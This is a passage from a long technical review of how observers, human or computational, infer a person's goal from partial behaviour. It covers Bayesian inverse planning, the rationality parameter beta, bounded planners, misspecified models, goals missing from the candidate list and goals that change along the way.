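The network's accuracy falls from 58.5% to 55.6% at the very end of the walk because the network averages its internal summaries of all the steps, which gives the final position little influence, and because nothing in its input marks that the walk is over. The observer with the movement model doesn't have this problem, but it is still wrong on 7% of completed walks. As in the grid example with a candidate next to A, a person who has reached one place could be on the way to another just beyond it.

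### Everyday activities

People also reveal goals through their actions, even when they stay in one place. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on eight such goals, including a morning routine and a session of office work. The researchers built 15,002 episodes by joining short recordings of single actions, such as yawning or making a phone call, rather than recording anyone performing a whole routine. All the recordings in an episode show the same person, and an episode has about seven actions on average.

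Their system combines neural networks with rules about which actions can belong to which goal. They compared it with a plain sequence model, a neural network that reads the actions in order without these rules:

| Share of actions seen | Soleimani and colleagues' system | Plain sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| 75% | 81.4% | 78.1% |

Random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. A quarter of a seven-action episode, rounded up, is two actions, so two actions are often enough to identify the goal.

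Most of this early accuracy comes from how the episodes are made. A model that counts the actions but ignores their order was right 77.3% of the time at the halfway point, almost the same as the full system. An untrained method, in which each action votes for every goal it can belong to, was right 67.4% of the time. Even the first action in these episodes is evidence about the goal, whereas the first half of a walk may be on the way to many places.

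The rules don't improve the inference of the goal either. Without them, the system was right 78.2% of the time at the halfway point. They are meant to keep its predictions of the next actions consistent with the inferred goal, which helps only if that goal is right. In one episode, a person opened a bottle, fanned themselves, made a phone call, played with the phone, yawned and stretched. The true goal was a morning routine, but both systems inferred office work. The plain sequence model still predicted that the person would get dressed, and one of the next actions was putting on a jacket. The rules prevented the other system from making that prediction, because getting dressed isn't part of office work.

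All these figures are for systems that receive the correct name of every action they see. A real assistant would have to recognise the actions from its sensors. When Soleimani and colleagues used a recogniser that was right about 82% of the time, accuracy at the halfway point fell from 77.5% to 67.3%. Random errors in 20% of the actions reduced it only to 73.5%. The recogniser tends to confuse actions that look alike, and several such mistakes in one episode can point to the same wrong goal. Training the system on some of the recogniser's mistakes raised accuracy with recognised actions only from 67.3% to 68.9%.

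Accuracy fell even further when familiar activities and goals appeared in new combinations. Some groups of activities can belong to more than one goal, and for each such group the researchers left its pairing with one goal out of the training data. Halfway through episodes with these missing pairings, the system was right 53.9% of the time when given the correct action names and 43.2% when given recognised ones. A person who pursues a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way would cause the same problem.

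### Comparing the studies

The two systems chose among different numbers of goals, so these figures don't show that everyday activities are easier to interpret than walks. At the halfway point, Soleimani and colleagues' system was right 77.5% of the time with eight possible goals, and Doering and colleagues' network was right 36.3% of the time with 24. The first was about six times as accurate as random guessing, and the second almost nine times. These ratios aren't a fair comparison either, because a system with eight equally common goals can never be more than eight times as accurate as chance.

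"Halfway" also means different things in different studies. It is half of the time steps in the reaching study, half of the points along the route in the walking study, and half of the actions in the activities study, where one action may take much longer than another. The driving errors are in kilometres and depend on the size of the city and the length of the trips. A system could be a few hundred metres off and still predict the wrong building, or it could predict the right neighbourhood from the start because all the driver's usual destinations are there.

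Comparing methods within a study is safer, provided they faced the same test. The studies also differ in when accuracy rises. For everyday activities, seeing three quarters of the episode instead of half raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points. For walkers, seeing 90% of the path instead of 60% raised it by about 30 points for the observer with the movement model. This fits the earlier finding that confidence grows when people with different goals would act differently. But researchers decided which actions belong to which goal in the activity study and where the destinations are in the walking study, so results could differ in real homes and streets.

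Few of these tests used real behaviour. The drivers and taxi passengers were pursuing their own goals, as were the road users in the tests of WoRD. But the walkers were simulated, the episodes of everyday activity were assembled from clips, and the people reaching for balls were following on-screen instructions.

Gaurav and Ziebart's log loss is the only result above that scores the predicted probabilities, so the others don't show how confident the systems were in the true goal.

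## How do human observers' judgements grow, and do models match them?

Psychologists measure people's confidence by stopping an animation partway and asking how likely each goal is. Baker and colleagues did this with cartoon aliens in a maze, which gave them a human version of the confidence curve.

Baker and colleagues showed sixteen people 99 animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Goals A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, and goal C was in one of four places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, either solid or with a gap in the middle. Each animation stopped at an informative moment, such as after 7, 10 or 11 steps. The viewer then chose the most likely goal and rated the other two against it, on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The shortest animations came first, so that nobody saw the end of a path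 before judging its beginning. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one and then averaged them across people.

While the alien was going round a solid wall, people rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because the best routes to both are nearly the same up to that point. Once it had passed the wall, a single step towards either goal was enough to make people confident that the alien was heading there. If the wall had a gap and the alien went round anyway, people rated B lower from early on, because an alien heading for B could have taken the shortcut through the gap.

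### Four models of the alien

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models of how an alien behaves:

- In the fixed-goal model, the alien has one goal throughout, and any detour is noise.
- In the changing-goal model, the alien may switch to another goal after any step.
- In the subgoal model, the alien may visit some other point on its way to the final goal.
- The last-move rule ignores everything except the latest step and favours whatever the alien has just moved towards.

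The first three use Boltzmann-rational step probabilities, and the last-move rule is the changing-goal model with its memory removed. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier report on two of the experiments, give the update for changing goals. With two goals and a probability γ of switching, the observer adjusts the posterior before each new move:

P(A before the next move) = (1 − γ) · P(A now) + γ · P(B now)

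Bayes' rule then applies as usual. The adjustment pulls the posterior back towards 50% at every step, so old evidence gradually fades.

On the two-goal grid from earlier, suppose the walker goes up, up, left, left, and then steps right, towards B. With β = 1, the posterior of A depends heavily on γ:

| Observer's model | A after the second left | A after the step right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (γ = 0) | 98% | 92% |
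| Changing goal (γ = 0.25) | 94% | 36% |
| Last move only (γ = 0.5) | 88% | 18% |

The fixed-goal observer treats one step right as a small error on the way to A, but when γ is 0.25, the same step shifts the observer's top guess away from A.

### What a turn reveals

The most revealing ratings came just before and just after a turn, in mazes where the wall had a gap. In one maze, the alien had gone round the wall instead of through the gap. By step 10 it was past the wall, and its latest moves were equally consistent with goals A and B. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move rule rated them about equally, so people must have been taking the earlier route into account.

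At step 11, some aliens made another ambiguous move, and people continued to favour A. When other aliens stepped clearly towards B, people switched to B at once. After that step, the fixed-goal model still favoured A, because one step couldn't outweigh the earlier evidence, and the subgoal model shifted only weakly. The changing-goal model matched people in both cases.

Two further experiments tested other kinds of judgement. In one, 16 new people saw a longer path and then rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people watched an alien reach a goal up to four times, often by a detour, and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. These are the correlations between each model and the average ratings, after a correction for overfitting:

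| Model | Judging during the path | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

A high correlation with people's ratings is weak evidence for a model, since even the last-move rule reached 0.96 in the first experiment. Most of the animations show an alien heading fairly directly for one goal, and all four models agree in those cases. The evidence against the last-move rule comes mainly from the ratings at steps 10 and 11. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in scale. A model whose probabilities always lay halfway between people's ratings and one third would correlate perfectly with those ratings while being much less confident.

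The retrospective task favours changing goals partly because of its design. The fixed-goal and subgoal models must give the same answer for every point on a path, because the final goal never changes. But asking what the alien had in mind at a particular moment suggests that its goal might have been different at another, and Baker and colleagues accept that the task may have biased people towards changing goals. The subgoal model's poor result may also depend on its details, since a version in their 2007 paper reached 0.78 on what appears to be the same task.

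Predicting an alien's new route requires a different explanation of its movements, one that includes subgoals. If an alien passes through the same empty square from several starting points, it probably wants to go there. People became more confident of a subgoal as they saw more of these detours, especially when the detours were long. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, while the changing-goal model explained each detour as a change of goal and so predicted further random changes of goal.

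No single model fits all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of explanation that best suits all the behaviour they have seen. To support this, they calculated how probable each model made the full set of paths in each experiment, without using human ratings. The changing-goal model gave the paths the highest probability in the first two experiments and the subgoal model did in the third, the same models that came first in the table. This match is encouraging, but there were only three experiments, and the researchers designed the paths themselves.

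The best-fitting γ for judgements during the path was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the alien draws a new goal after every step. Baker and colleagues call this low, but with three equally likely goals, an alien with a γ of 0.25 would keep the same goal for ten steps only about one time in six. People probably don't believe anyone is so fickle. The fitted value may instead reflect something simpler, such as giving more weight to recent moves.

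### Planners who look only part of the way ahead

All these models assume that the alien knows the best route and sometimes fails to follow it. People also make mistakes in planning, such as walking to a locked door and only then remembering that they need the key. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* accounts for such mistakes with sequential inverse plan search, a method that treats people as planners with a limited search budget.

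One of its test problems is a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The player wants one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In the model, the player starts with a random budget, the number of situations they will consider before moving. They search from their current position and tend to explore situations that look promising:

P(explore s) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated cost remaining) / noise)

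When the budget runs out, the player follows the partial plan found so far, then searches again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. With the settings used in the accuracy tests, the budget averaged 38 situations. If the estimate of the remaining cost leaves out locked doors, the player may walk straight towards a gem without the keys they need.

The observer can't calculate the exact posterior, because that would mean adding up every plan the player might have made. The method uses a sample of hypotheses instead, called *particles*:

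1. The observer draws a set of particles, each with a goal from the prior. The accuracy tests used ten per candidate goal.
2. When the player acts, each particle's plan has to cover the new step. If it already does, nothing more is needed. If not, the observer draws a new budget and searches a little further towards that particle's goal.
3. The observer multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if the particle's plan were the real one.
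4. The posterior of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

If a few particles hold most of the weight, the observer copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. An optional step then proposes new goals or plans, so that a goal can return after losing all its particles. Much of the time saved comes from the second step, which extends only the plans that need it, because most don't at any given moment.

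In the maze, the model allows for small errors in the observed position, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. After reweighting, a particle whose plan leads one square away from the player's real position has about 1/3,000 the weight of one that fits. A few moves can therefore make the observer nearly certain.

In Block Words, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. These are the results after a quarter, a half and three quarters of each trajectory:

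| Method | Posterior of the true goal | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential inverse plan search | 0.47, 0.83, 0.90 | 78%, 84%, 91% |
| Strongest Boltzmann baseline | 0.20, 0.29, 0.45 | 73%, 80%, 96% |
| Plan recognition, adapted from Ramírez and Geffner | 0.37, 0.77, 0.91 | 98%, 98%, 100% |

The paper's supplement gives the plan-recognition results separately for optimal and imperfect trajectories. The last row pools them in a ratio of one to two, and pooling at this ratio reproduces the other two rows.

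The Boltzmann baseline had an unrealistic advantage because it received the situations in the test trajectories in advance and could concentrate its calculations on them. Without this help, its posterior for the true word was still only 0.21 at the three-quarter point.

With the help, the baseline overtook sequential inverse plan search in top-1 accuracy by the end, although its posterior for the true word was half as high. A posterior of 45% is usually enough to rank first among five words. The baseline treats each action as weak evidence, because a noisy player might have done it anyway, but small advantages for the true word add up. It also keeps considering all five words, whereas sequential inverse plan search can lose the true word if none of its ten particles contains a plan like the player's.

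This seems to have happened on the optimal trajectories. At the three-quarter point, sequential inverse plan search gave the true word an average probability of 0.78, and most of its posteriors were close to 0 or 1. Its top guess was right 80% of the time, compared with 97% on the imperfect trajectories. The imperfect trajectories were probably easier for the method because they came from the same planner model it assumes, with the same settings.

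The gap between 0.45 and 0.90 also depends on the baseline's rationality parameter, which was 1. A higher value would have made the baseline more confident. In Block Words, the main advantage of sequential inverse plan search over plan recognition was speed. It took about 4 seconds per step instead of 26 to 39, but plan recognition did at least as well by the end.

### Do people make the same inferences?

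The paper also compared the methods with eight human observers (five according to the supplement) in a pilot study. They watched ten trajectories in the gem maze, six of them with a clear mistake, and rated the gems every six steps. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with sequential inverse plan search and 0.51 with the Boltzmann baseline.

In one trajectory, the player picks up a key and unlocks a door, then turns back for a second key that only the blue gem requires. People first favoured the yellow gem and switched to blue when the player turned back. Sequential inverse plan search did the same. The Boltzmann baseline kept giving yellow a high probability, because in its model a player heading for yellow could easily undo some steps by accident.

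In another example, the player uses their only key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem, which puts that gem permanently out of reach. Sequential inverse plan search still infers that the blue gem is the goal. The Boltzmann baseline infers the red gem, and the plan-recognition method defaults to equal probabilities for all three gems.

The pilot was too small to establish much, and the method's estimate of remaining distance varied across the published examples. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extending the planner model to include slips in carrying out a plan and, in Block Words, temporary confusion about the goal. The model's correlation with average human judgements was 0.87 in the gem maze (18 people) and 0.86 in Block Words (27 people). *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*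 (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.88, for a different planning model. In that study, 60 people saw an action on some blocks and inferred which of two arrangements the agent wanted.

In Alanqary and colleagues' experiments, people could recognise a goal that the player had just made impossible. When a player wasted a key on the first door to the red gem, people inferred that the red gem was the goal as soon as the door opened, while the Boltzmann model's probability for it fell. In Block Words, a player who wanted "pear" stacked "paer". People recognised the misspelling, but the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

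The simpler Boltzmann model wasn't always worse than the full model. In Block Words, it also correlated highly with people's judgements when planning mistakes took only one or two actions to undo, presumably because a short detour looks much like a slip. In the gem maze, it fitted people's judgements slightly better than the full model when the player's only mistakes were slips.

People could infer the player's goal despite a mistake without identifying the mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether the player had made one, 81% of people noticed it in the gem maze and 70% in Block Words.

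### When people must think of the goal themselves

These experiments gave people a short list of goals, which they usually lack in everyday life. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed the list from Block Words. A hundred people watched a player stack letters and typed guesses at the word, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, 145 to 807 words were possible.

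Their model adds a step to sequential inverse plan search that proposes possible goals. After each action, it proposes a few words that could complete the partly built tower, then checks them against everything the player has done. If the blocks spell "ink", it may propose "pink". If the player then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the player would have to move the T again.

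Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how similar the model's probabilities were to people's by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. This score is strict enough that if people are divided equally between "pink" and "sink", a model that gives "pink" a probability of 1 scores only 0.33. The best version of the model scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposing words without checking them. Two random halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other, so even the best model did not capture part of what people had in common.

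The version that behaved most like people kept only two particles, which suggests that people consider few goals at once. In one puzzle the word was "chump", but the early moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Most people didn't think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, while exact inference gave it a substantial probability by the tenth. A person's confidence in the true goal can therefore stay at zero because the goal hasn't occurred to them. People were also slow to drop a wrong guess that the first few moves had encouraged.

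### Pauses and difficulty

Human observers can also notice how long someone hesitates and how hard each goal would be. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, tested both cues with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. They analysed the responses of 95 people, who first solved puzzles themselves and then judged which of two targets another player was trying to reach. Some targets were impossible to reach.

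Before seeing any move, people leaned towards the possible target, with an average confidence of 59%. Difficulty seems to explain this better than impossibility does. When one target was easy, people favoured it to the same extent whether the other was hard or impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a prior based on a difficulty score:

difficulty(g) = 5 + min(26, length of the shortest solution)

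P(A) = difficulty(B) / (difficulty(A) + difficulty(B))

An impossible target gets the maximum score of 31. If A takes 7 steps and B takes 19, their scores are 12 and 24, so A has a prior probability of 67%. Across the 20 puzzles, the correlation between this prior and people's average judgements was 0.91.

Once movement was informative, it affected observers' judgements far more than difficulty did. A move towards the possible target raised average confidence in that target from 56% to 81%, and a move towards the impossible one lowered that confidence to 24%.

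The length of a pause affected confidence less than the direction of movement did. In puzzles with one easy target, confidence in that target began at 69%. It rose to 86% if the player moved after a short pause and to 75% after a long one. A short pause rather than a long one multiplied the odds by about 2, while moving one way rather than the other multiplied them by about 13. These factors are rough, because Zhang and colleagues converted a six-point scale into probabilities and counted "very confident" as 100%.

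In other puzzles, one target had two good routes and the other had one. A long pause might mean that the player was choosing between the two routes, but it hardly affected people's judgements (56% for the one-route target after a long pause, 58% after a short one). People gave pauses less weight here than in the puzzles with a hard and an easy target, which was reasonable because pauses were less informative here. When the same people had solved the puzzles themselves, they had paused for 6.8 seconds with two good routes and 5.9 with one, compared with 7.8 seconds for hard targets and 2.8 for easy ones.

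The model that best fitted all the judgements combined the difficulty prior with a simulated player who plans while moving, and left out pauses. Including pauses improved the fit for the puzzles with an easy target but slightly worsened it overall. Ramírez and Geffner's method fitted much less well, but the test put it at a disadvantage because it can't handle impossible goals and treated the moves in two of the three kinds of puzzle as uninformative.

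### Matching people is not the same as being right

A high correlation with human judgements shows that a model resembles human observers, who can be wrong about the goal. Baker and colleagues chose each alien's goal before drawing its path, so the alien that went round the wall and then turned towards B had been going to B all along, by a poor route. At step 10, people wrongly favoured A, and so did the changing-goal model. After the turn, the model inferred a change of goal that had not happened.

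A model that fits human judgements better can be less accurate at inferring the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simulated the player's planning in the open-ended word game in two ways. The better-informed search gave the true word a higher probability but fitted human guesses slightly less well.

Researchers can invent trajectories to test whether a model resembles human observers, but testing whether it can infer people's goals requires trajectories from people who really had those goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* includes a small test of the second kind, with five people who each carried out 30 assigned tasks. Three-quarters of the way through a trajectory, sequential inverse plan search ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% in Block Words. On trajectories from its own planner model, the figures were 73% and 87%. The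 published results for human players don't include the Boltzmann baseline, so they can't show whether the method whose judgements are closer to human observers' is also better at inferring people's goals.

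## What happens when the observer's model of the person is wrong?

The people who misjudged the alien in Baker and colleagues' maze needed only one clear step to correct themselves. Some other errors in an observer's model are harder to correct, and confidence in a false goal can grow as the person continues.

### Drift towards a false goal

If the observer's model is right, the log odds of the true goal against a rival rise on average. To find the average change when the model is wrong, we need the probabilities with which the person really acts, R(a | s), as well as the ones the observer assumes. For two goals A and B, the average change in the log odds of A from one step is

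Σ R(a | s) · log [P(a | s, A) / P(a | s, B)] = D(R‖B) − D(R‖A)

D(R‖A) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the observer expects from someone heading for A. The log odds therefore drift towards the goal whose predicted behaviour is closer to the real behaviour, even if that is not the true goal. If the model is right and the goal is A, D(R‖A) is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

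Suppose the walker in the two-goal example is heading for A, but the ground to the left is flooded and the observer doesn't know it. The walker goes up or right with probability 0.4 each, and left or down with probability 0.1 each. The divergence of this behaviour from what the observer expects is 0.63 for A and 0.03 for B. The log odds of A therefore fall by 0.60 per step on average, and after about five average steps the observer is 95% sure of B.

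Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, prove a general version of this result, extending Berk's 1966 work. They study someone who learns from the results of their own actions, using a model that may leave out the truth. In the long run, the learner's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with nearly the smallest divergence from reality. A single walk may end long before that. The walker may also leave the flooded area and start to behave as the observer expects, which reverses the drift.

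If two wrong hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the average drift is zero, but the observer may still become confident in one of them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an observer who believes a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 92% chance that the observer is at least 94% sure of a wrong answer.

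An observer with a wrong model of the person can still infer the right goal. Even if the model predicts the person's steps poorly given the true goal, that goal will still stand out as long as the predictions given the other goals are worse.

### Misjudging how consistent the person is

The rationality parameter β is easy to get wrong. In the two-goal example, one step to the left gives A a posterior of 0.60 if the observer assumes that β is 0.2, 0.88 if it is 1, and 0.998 if it is 3. Suppose β is really 1 and the two goals are equally common. After a sideways first step, observers with all three assumptions make the same guess and are right 88% of the time, so the one who assumes 0.2 is underconfident and the one who assumes 3 is overconfident.

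With more goals, a wrong β can also change the observer's top guess. In the three-goal example, where C is straight ahead, suppose the walker goes up three times and then left. With β = 1, the observer gives A 49% and C 45%. With β = 0.5, the observer gives C 43% and A 41%, because it more readily treats the step left as a slip on the way to C. With β = 3, it gives A 96%.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a more reassuring result about inferring reward functions. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with the wrong β still infers a reward function that ranks all possible ways of behaving in the right order. No other error in the behavioural model has this property. The top guess can still change as described above, because the theorem assumes that the observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation, and four moves reveal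 far less than that.

Instead of choosing β in advance, the observer can infer it along with the goal. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, assign a probability to each combination of goal and β, and update them all after each action:

P(g, β | x, a) ∝ P(a | s, g, β) · P(g, β | x)

The posterior of a goal is the sum of its probabilities over all values of β. About ten values are enough in practice, so the calculation is fast.

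The next table compares this method with a fixed β on the two-goal grid. The last observer initially treats β = 0.2, 1 and 3 as equally likely.

| Observer's β | Posterior of A after left | After left, left | After left, right, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.998 | >0.999 | 0.998 |
| Inferred | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

With a fixed β, the observer is as confident after three moves as after one, because a step right cancels a step left. An observer who infers β becomes less confident, because someone who reverses direction twice probably has a low β, which makes all three steps weaker evidence. By the third move, this observer assigns a probability of 69% to β = 0.2.

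Fisac and colleagues interpret β as the observer's confidence in the model rather than as a property of the person. A low β may mean that the person is erratic, but it may also mean that they are sensibly avoiding something the observer can't see. Since the model may fit well at one moment and badly at the next, their method slowly evens out the probabilities of the different values of β, so that old evidence counts for less. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) does this by mixing a small share ε of the initial probabilities back in before each update:

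P(β before the next action) = (1 − ε) · P(β now) + ε · P(β at the start)

To test their method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same space. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill the drone didn't know about, the drone that inferred β generally kept farther away from them and reached its destination sooner. In a third test, where people walked to two known goals and then to one that wasn't on the list, inferring β saved several seconds without bringing the drone closer to the person.

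These results measure the drone's safety and speed, not its confidence in the true goal. The people also couldn't react to the drone, because the simulation replayed walks they had already taken.

Masters and Sardina adjust β with a formula instead of inferring it. As described earlier, Ramírez and Geffner's method can become more confident in the leading goal when someone walks in circles. Masters and Sardina first measure how efficient the observed behaviour is under the most favourable goal:

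RM = max over g of [c(start→g) / c(start→g through O)]

This *rationality measure* (RM) is 1 if the person has followed a best route to at least one goal, and it falls as the person wastes effort whichever goal they have. The method then sets β to RM raised to a power γ and replaces the S-shaped curve with a plain exponential. In an example with three goals and γ = 2, the most likely goal has a probability of 98% when the agent first reaches a cell. This drops to 58% after one loop back to the cell, 43% after two, and 34% on the tenth visit, but the goals stay in the same order of probability.

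A drawback is that RM can never rise, because further movement can't shorten the shortest route through all the observations. Someone who wanders for a minute and then walks straight to a shop will still seem erratic on arrival. Fisac and colleagues' method can recover because it gradually gives older observations less weight.

### Mistakes that repeat

A model with a lower β treats people's errors as independent, but people often repeat the same error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The Boltzmann-rational model with a known reward function still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it doesn't use the earlier detours to predict the next one.

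Laidlaw and Dragan assign probabilities to whole policies instead. Before the observer sees any behaviour, the probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has a bad policy keeps to it. Each observed action makes the policies that fit it more probable, so after four days the observer expects the longer route.

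The same idea could apply to goal inference. Suppose someone makes four trips to the same unknown goal and always passes a pillar on the right. The observer sees only that part of each trip. Passing on the right has a probability of 12% if the goal is A and 88% if it is B. If the choices are independent, the four trips favour B by about 3,000 to 1. If the person chose a side once and kept to it out of habit, they favour B by only 7.4 to 1, because the last three trips add no evidence.

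There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies with roughly the right probabilities. They tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, by predicting a player's next action in three kitchens. The Boltzmann-rational model was no more accurate than random guessing in any kitchen. The policy model did nearly as well as behavioural cloning, which was trained on recordings of other games in the same kitchens. The policy model needed no human data in advance and adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

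The player's objective was known in these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring it to future work. They argue that if the Boltzmann-rational model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone. That claim is too strong when the observer only has to choose from a short list of goals. An observer could predict the commuter's route badly and still infer correctly that they are going to work, as long as the observer's model makes that route even less likely for the other destinations. Better predictions of behaviour should help in general, but the *Overcooked* results don't show how much they would raise confidence in the true goal.

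People may also be more consistent in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function β(s):

P(path) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) · cost(s))

where the sum runs over the situations along the path. A walker might have a β of 0.2 in a crowd and 1 in an empty corridor. A step to the left towards A would then raise its posterior from 50% to about 60% in the crowd and 88% in the corridor.

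β(s) and the cost appear in the formula only as a product. If someone goes out of their way to avoid a place, an observer can't tell from that person's paths alone whether they dislike it strongly or are merely very consistent there. This is one case of the wider difficulty of separating people's values from their errors. Lerner addresses it by studying several people doing the same task and assuming that they share the same costs but differ in β(s).

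Lerner planned to test whether this model would make goal inference more accurate, but never collected the human data. After learning β(s) for each of 20 people, the observer would have watched eight new walks by each person on a grid. Lerner would then have plotted the average likelihood of the true goal after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the path, for both the new model and the ordinary Boltzmann-rational one. The result would have been close to a confidence curve for real people with a personalised model. The paper reports only that the method recovered the settings of a simulated walker.

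### When the true goal is not on the list

Most methods assume the true goal is one of the candidates. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) notes that the standard definition of the task includes this assumption, and Elhadad and colleagues list it among the limitations of GRAIL.

Suppose the walker on the two-goal grid is going to a place far to the left that isn't on the observer's list of goals. The first two steps left raise the posterior of A to 98%. The third takes the walker past A's column and away from both goals, but still raises the posterior of A to 99%, because it is slightly less improbable for someone heading for A than for someone heading for B. Every further step left is equally improbable under both goals, so the posterior stays at 99%.

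One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", with its own prior and likelihood. In the next table, this hypothesis has a prior of 10%, goals A and B have 45% each, and a walker with an unlisted goal is equally likely to move in any of the four directions.

| Steps to the left | A, without the catch-all | A, with the catch-all | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
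| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Each step has a probability of 25% under the catch-all, while the later steps have a probability of only 6% under A. The catch-all becomes the most probable hypothesis only after the walker starts taking steps that make no sense for either listed goal. If the unlisted place were next to A, the observer would have no reason to doubt A until the walker passed it. The catch-all may also become the most probable hypothesis when someone is heading for A erratically, and it doesn't identify where the person is actually going.

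Inferring β helps less here. The observer who starts with β = 0.2, 1 and 3 equally likely is still 72% sure of A after six steps to the left. They decide the walker is erratic, but still have to divide all the probability between A and B.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, solve this problem by estimating a separate β for each goal. In their system, a person steers a robot arm with a keyboard, and the robot tries to infer the task and help. The estimate is

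β(g) = n · k / [2 · (λ + detour(g))]

Here n is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can move, and λ is a constant. The detour is the extra cost of the observed movement for someone with goal g, essentially Masters and Sardina's Δ₁. The posterior identifies the listed goal that fits best, and β(g) measures how well it fits. If β(g) is low for every listed goal, the robot concludes that the true goal is not on the list.

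Zurek and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm following the best path to an unlisted goal. The posterior probability of one listed goal quickly rose to nearly 100%, but the estimates of β stayed low enough that the robot would have left the person in full control. The robot then asked for demonstrations of the new task, used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a cost function from them, and added it to the list. When the person did the task again, β for the new goal rose as the movement went on.

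The method depends on a threshold below which β counts as low. A clumsy user's β could fall below the threshold even when their goal is listed, and the robot would then ask for demonstrations it didn't need. If a user's goal is unlisted but lies just beyond a listed one, β could stay above the threshold for most of the movement.

Another approach is to generate candidate goals while watching, as in the open-ended word game. Across the game's 16 puzzles, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that exact inference over every possible word gave the true word an average posterior probability of 15%. Their method gave it 15% to 18% while considering between two and 50 hypotheses at a time. Proposing words without checking them against the player's actions gave 13% to 14%, and human observers averaged 14%.

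These averages include guesses from early in each puzzle, when many words were still possible. The method's small lead over exact inference may not extend to others, because the researchers designed some of the 16 puzzles to mislead particular kinds of observer. Every true word was also in the dictionary, so the method had a complete list of possible goals, which a robot in a kitchen would not have.

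In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot also keeps probabilities over an open-ended set of goals. It can ask the person a question when the expected information is worth the interruption.

### When the goal changes on the way

A person may set out for the station, remember that they need cash, and turn towards a bank. An observer who assumes the goal is fixed still counts the earlier steps towards the station as evidence against the bank. Suppose the person takes ten steps that each favour the station by 7.4 to 1, then turns and takes steps that each favour the bank by the same amount. Ten steps after the turn, the observer has only returned to a 50% probability for each goal.

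A *switching model* allows the goal to change before every step, as in the changing-goal model of the alien. Suppose the observer assumes a 1% chance that the person switches goals at each step. After the first ten steps, the observer is 99.8% sure that the goal is the station, but three steps after the turn, the observer is 84% sure that it is the bank. Allowing for a small chance of switching barely reduces the observer's confidence while the evidence is strong, and it lets the observer recover much faster when the goal changes.

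The drawback is that the observer loses confidence when the person's steps give no evidence about the goal. After 50 steps along a street that leads to both places, the observer's confidence in the station falls from 99.8% to 68%, even though the person has done nothing unexpected.

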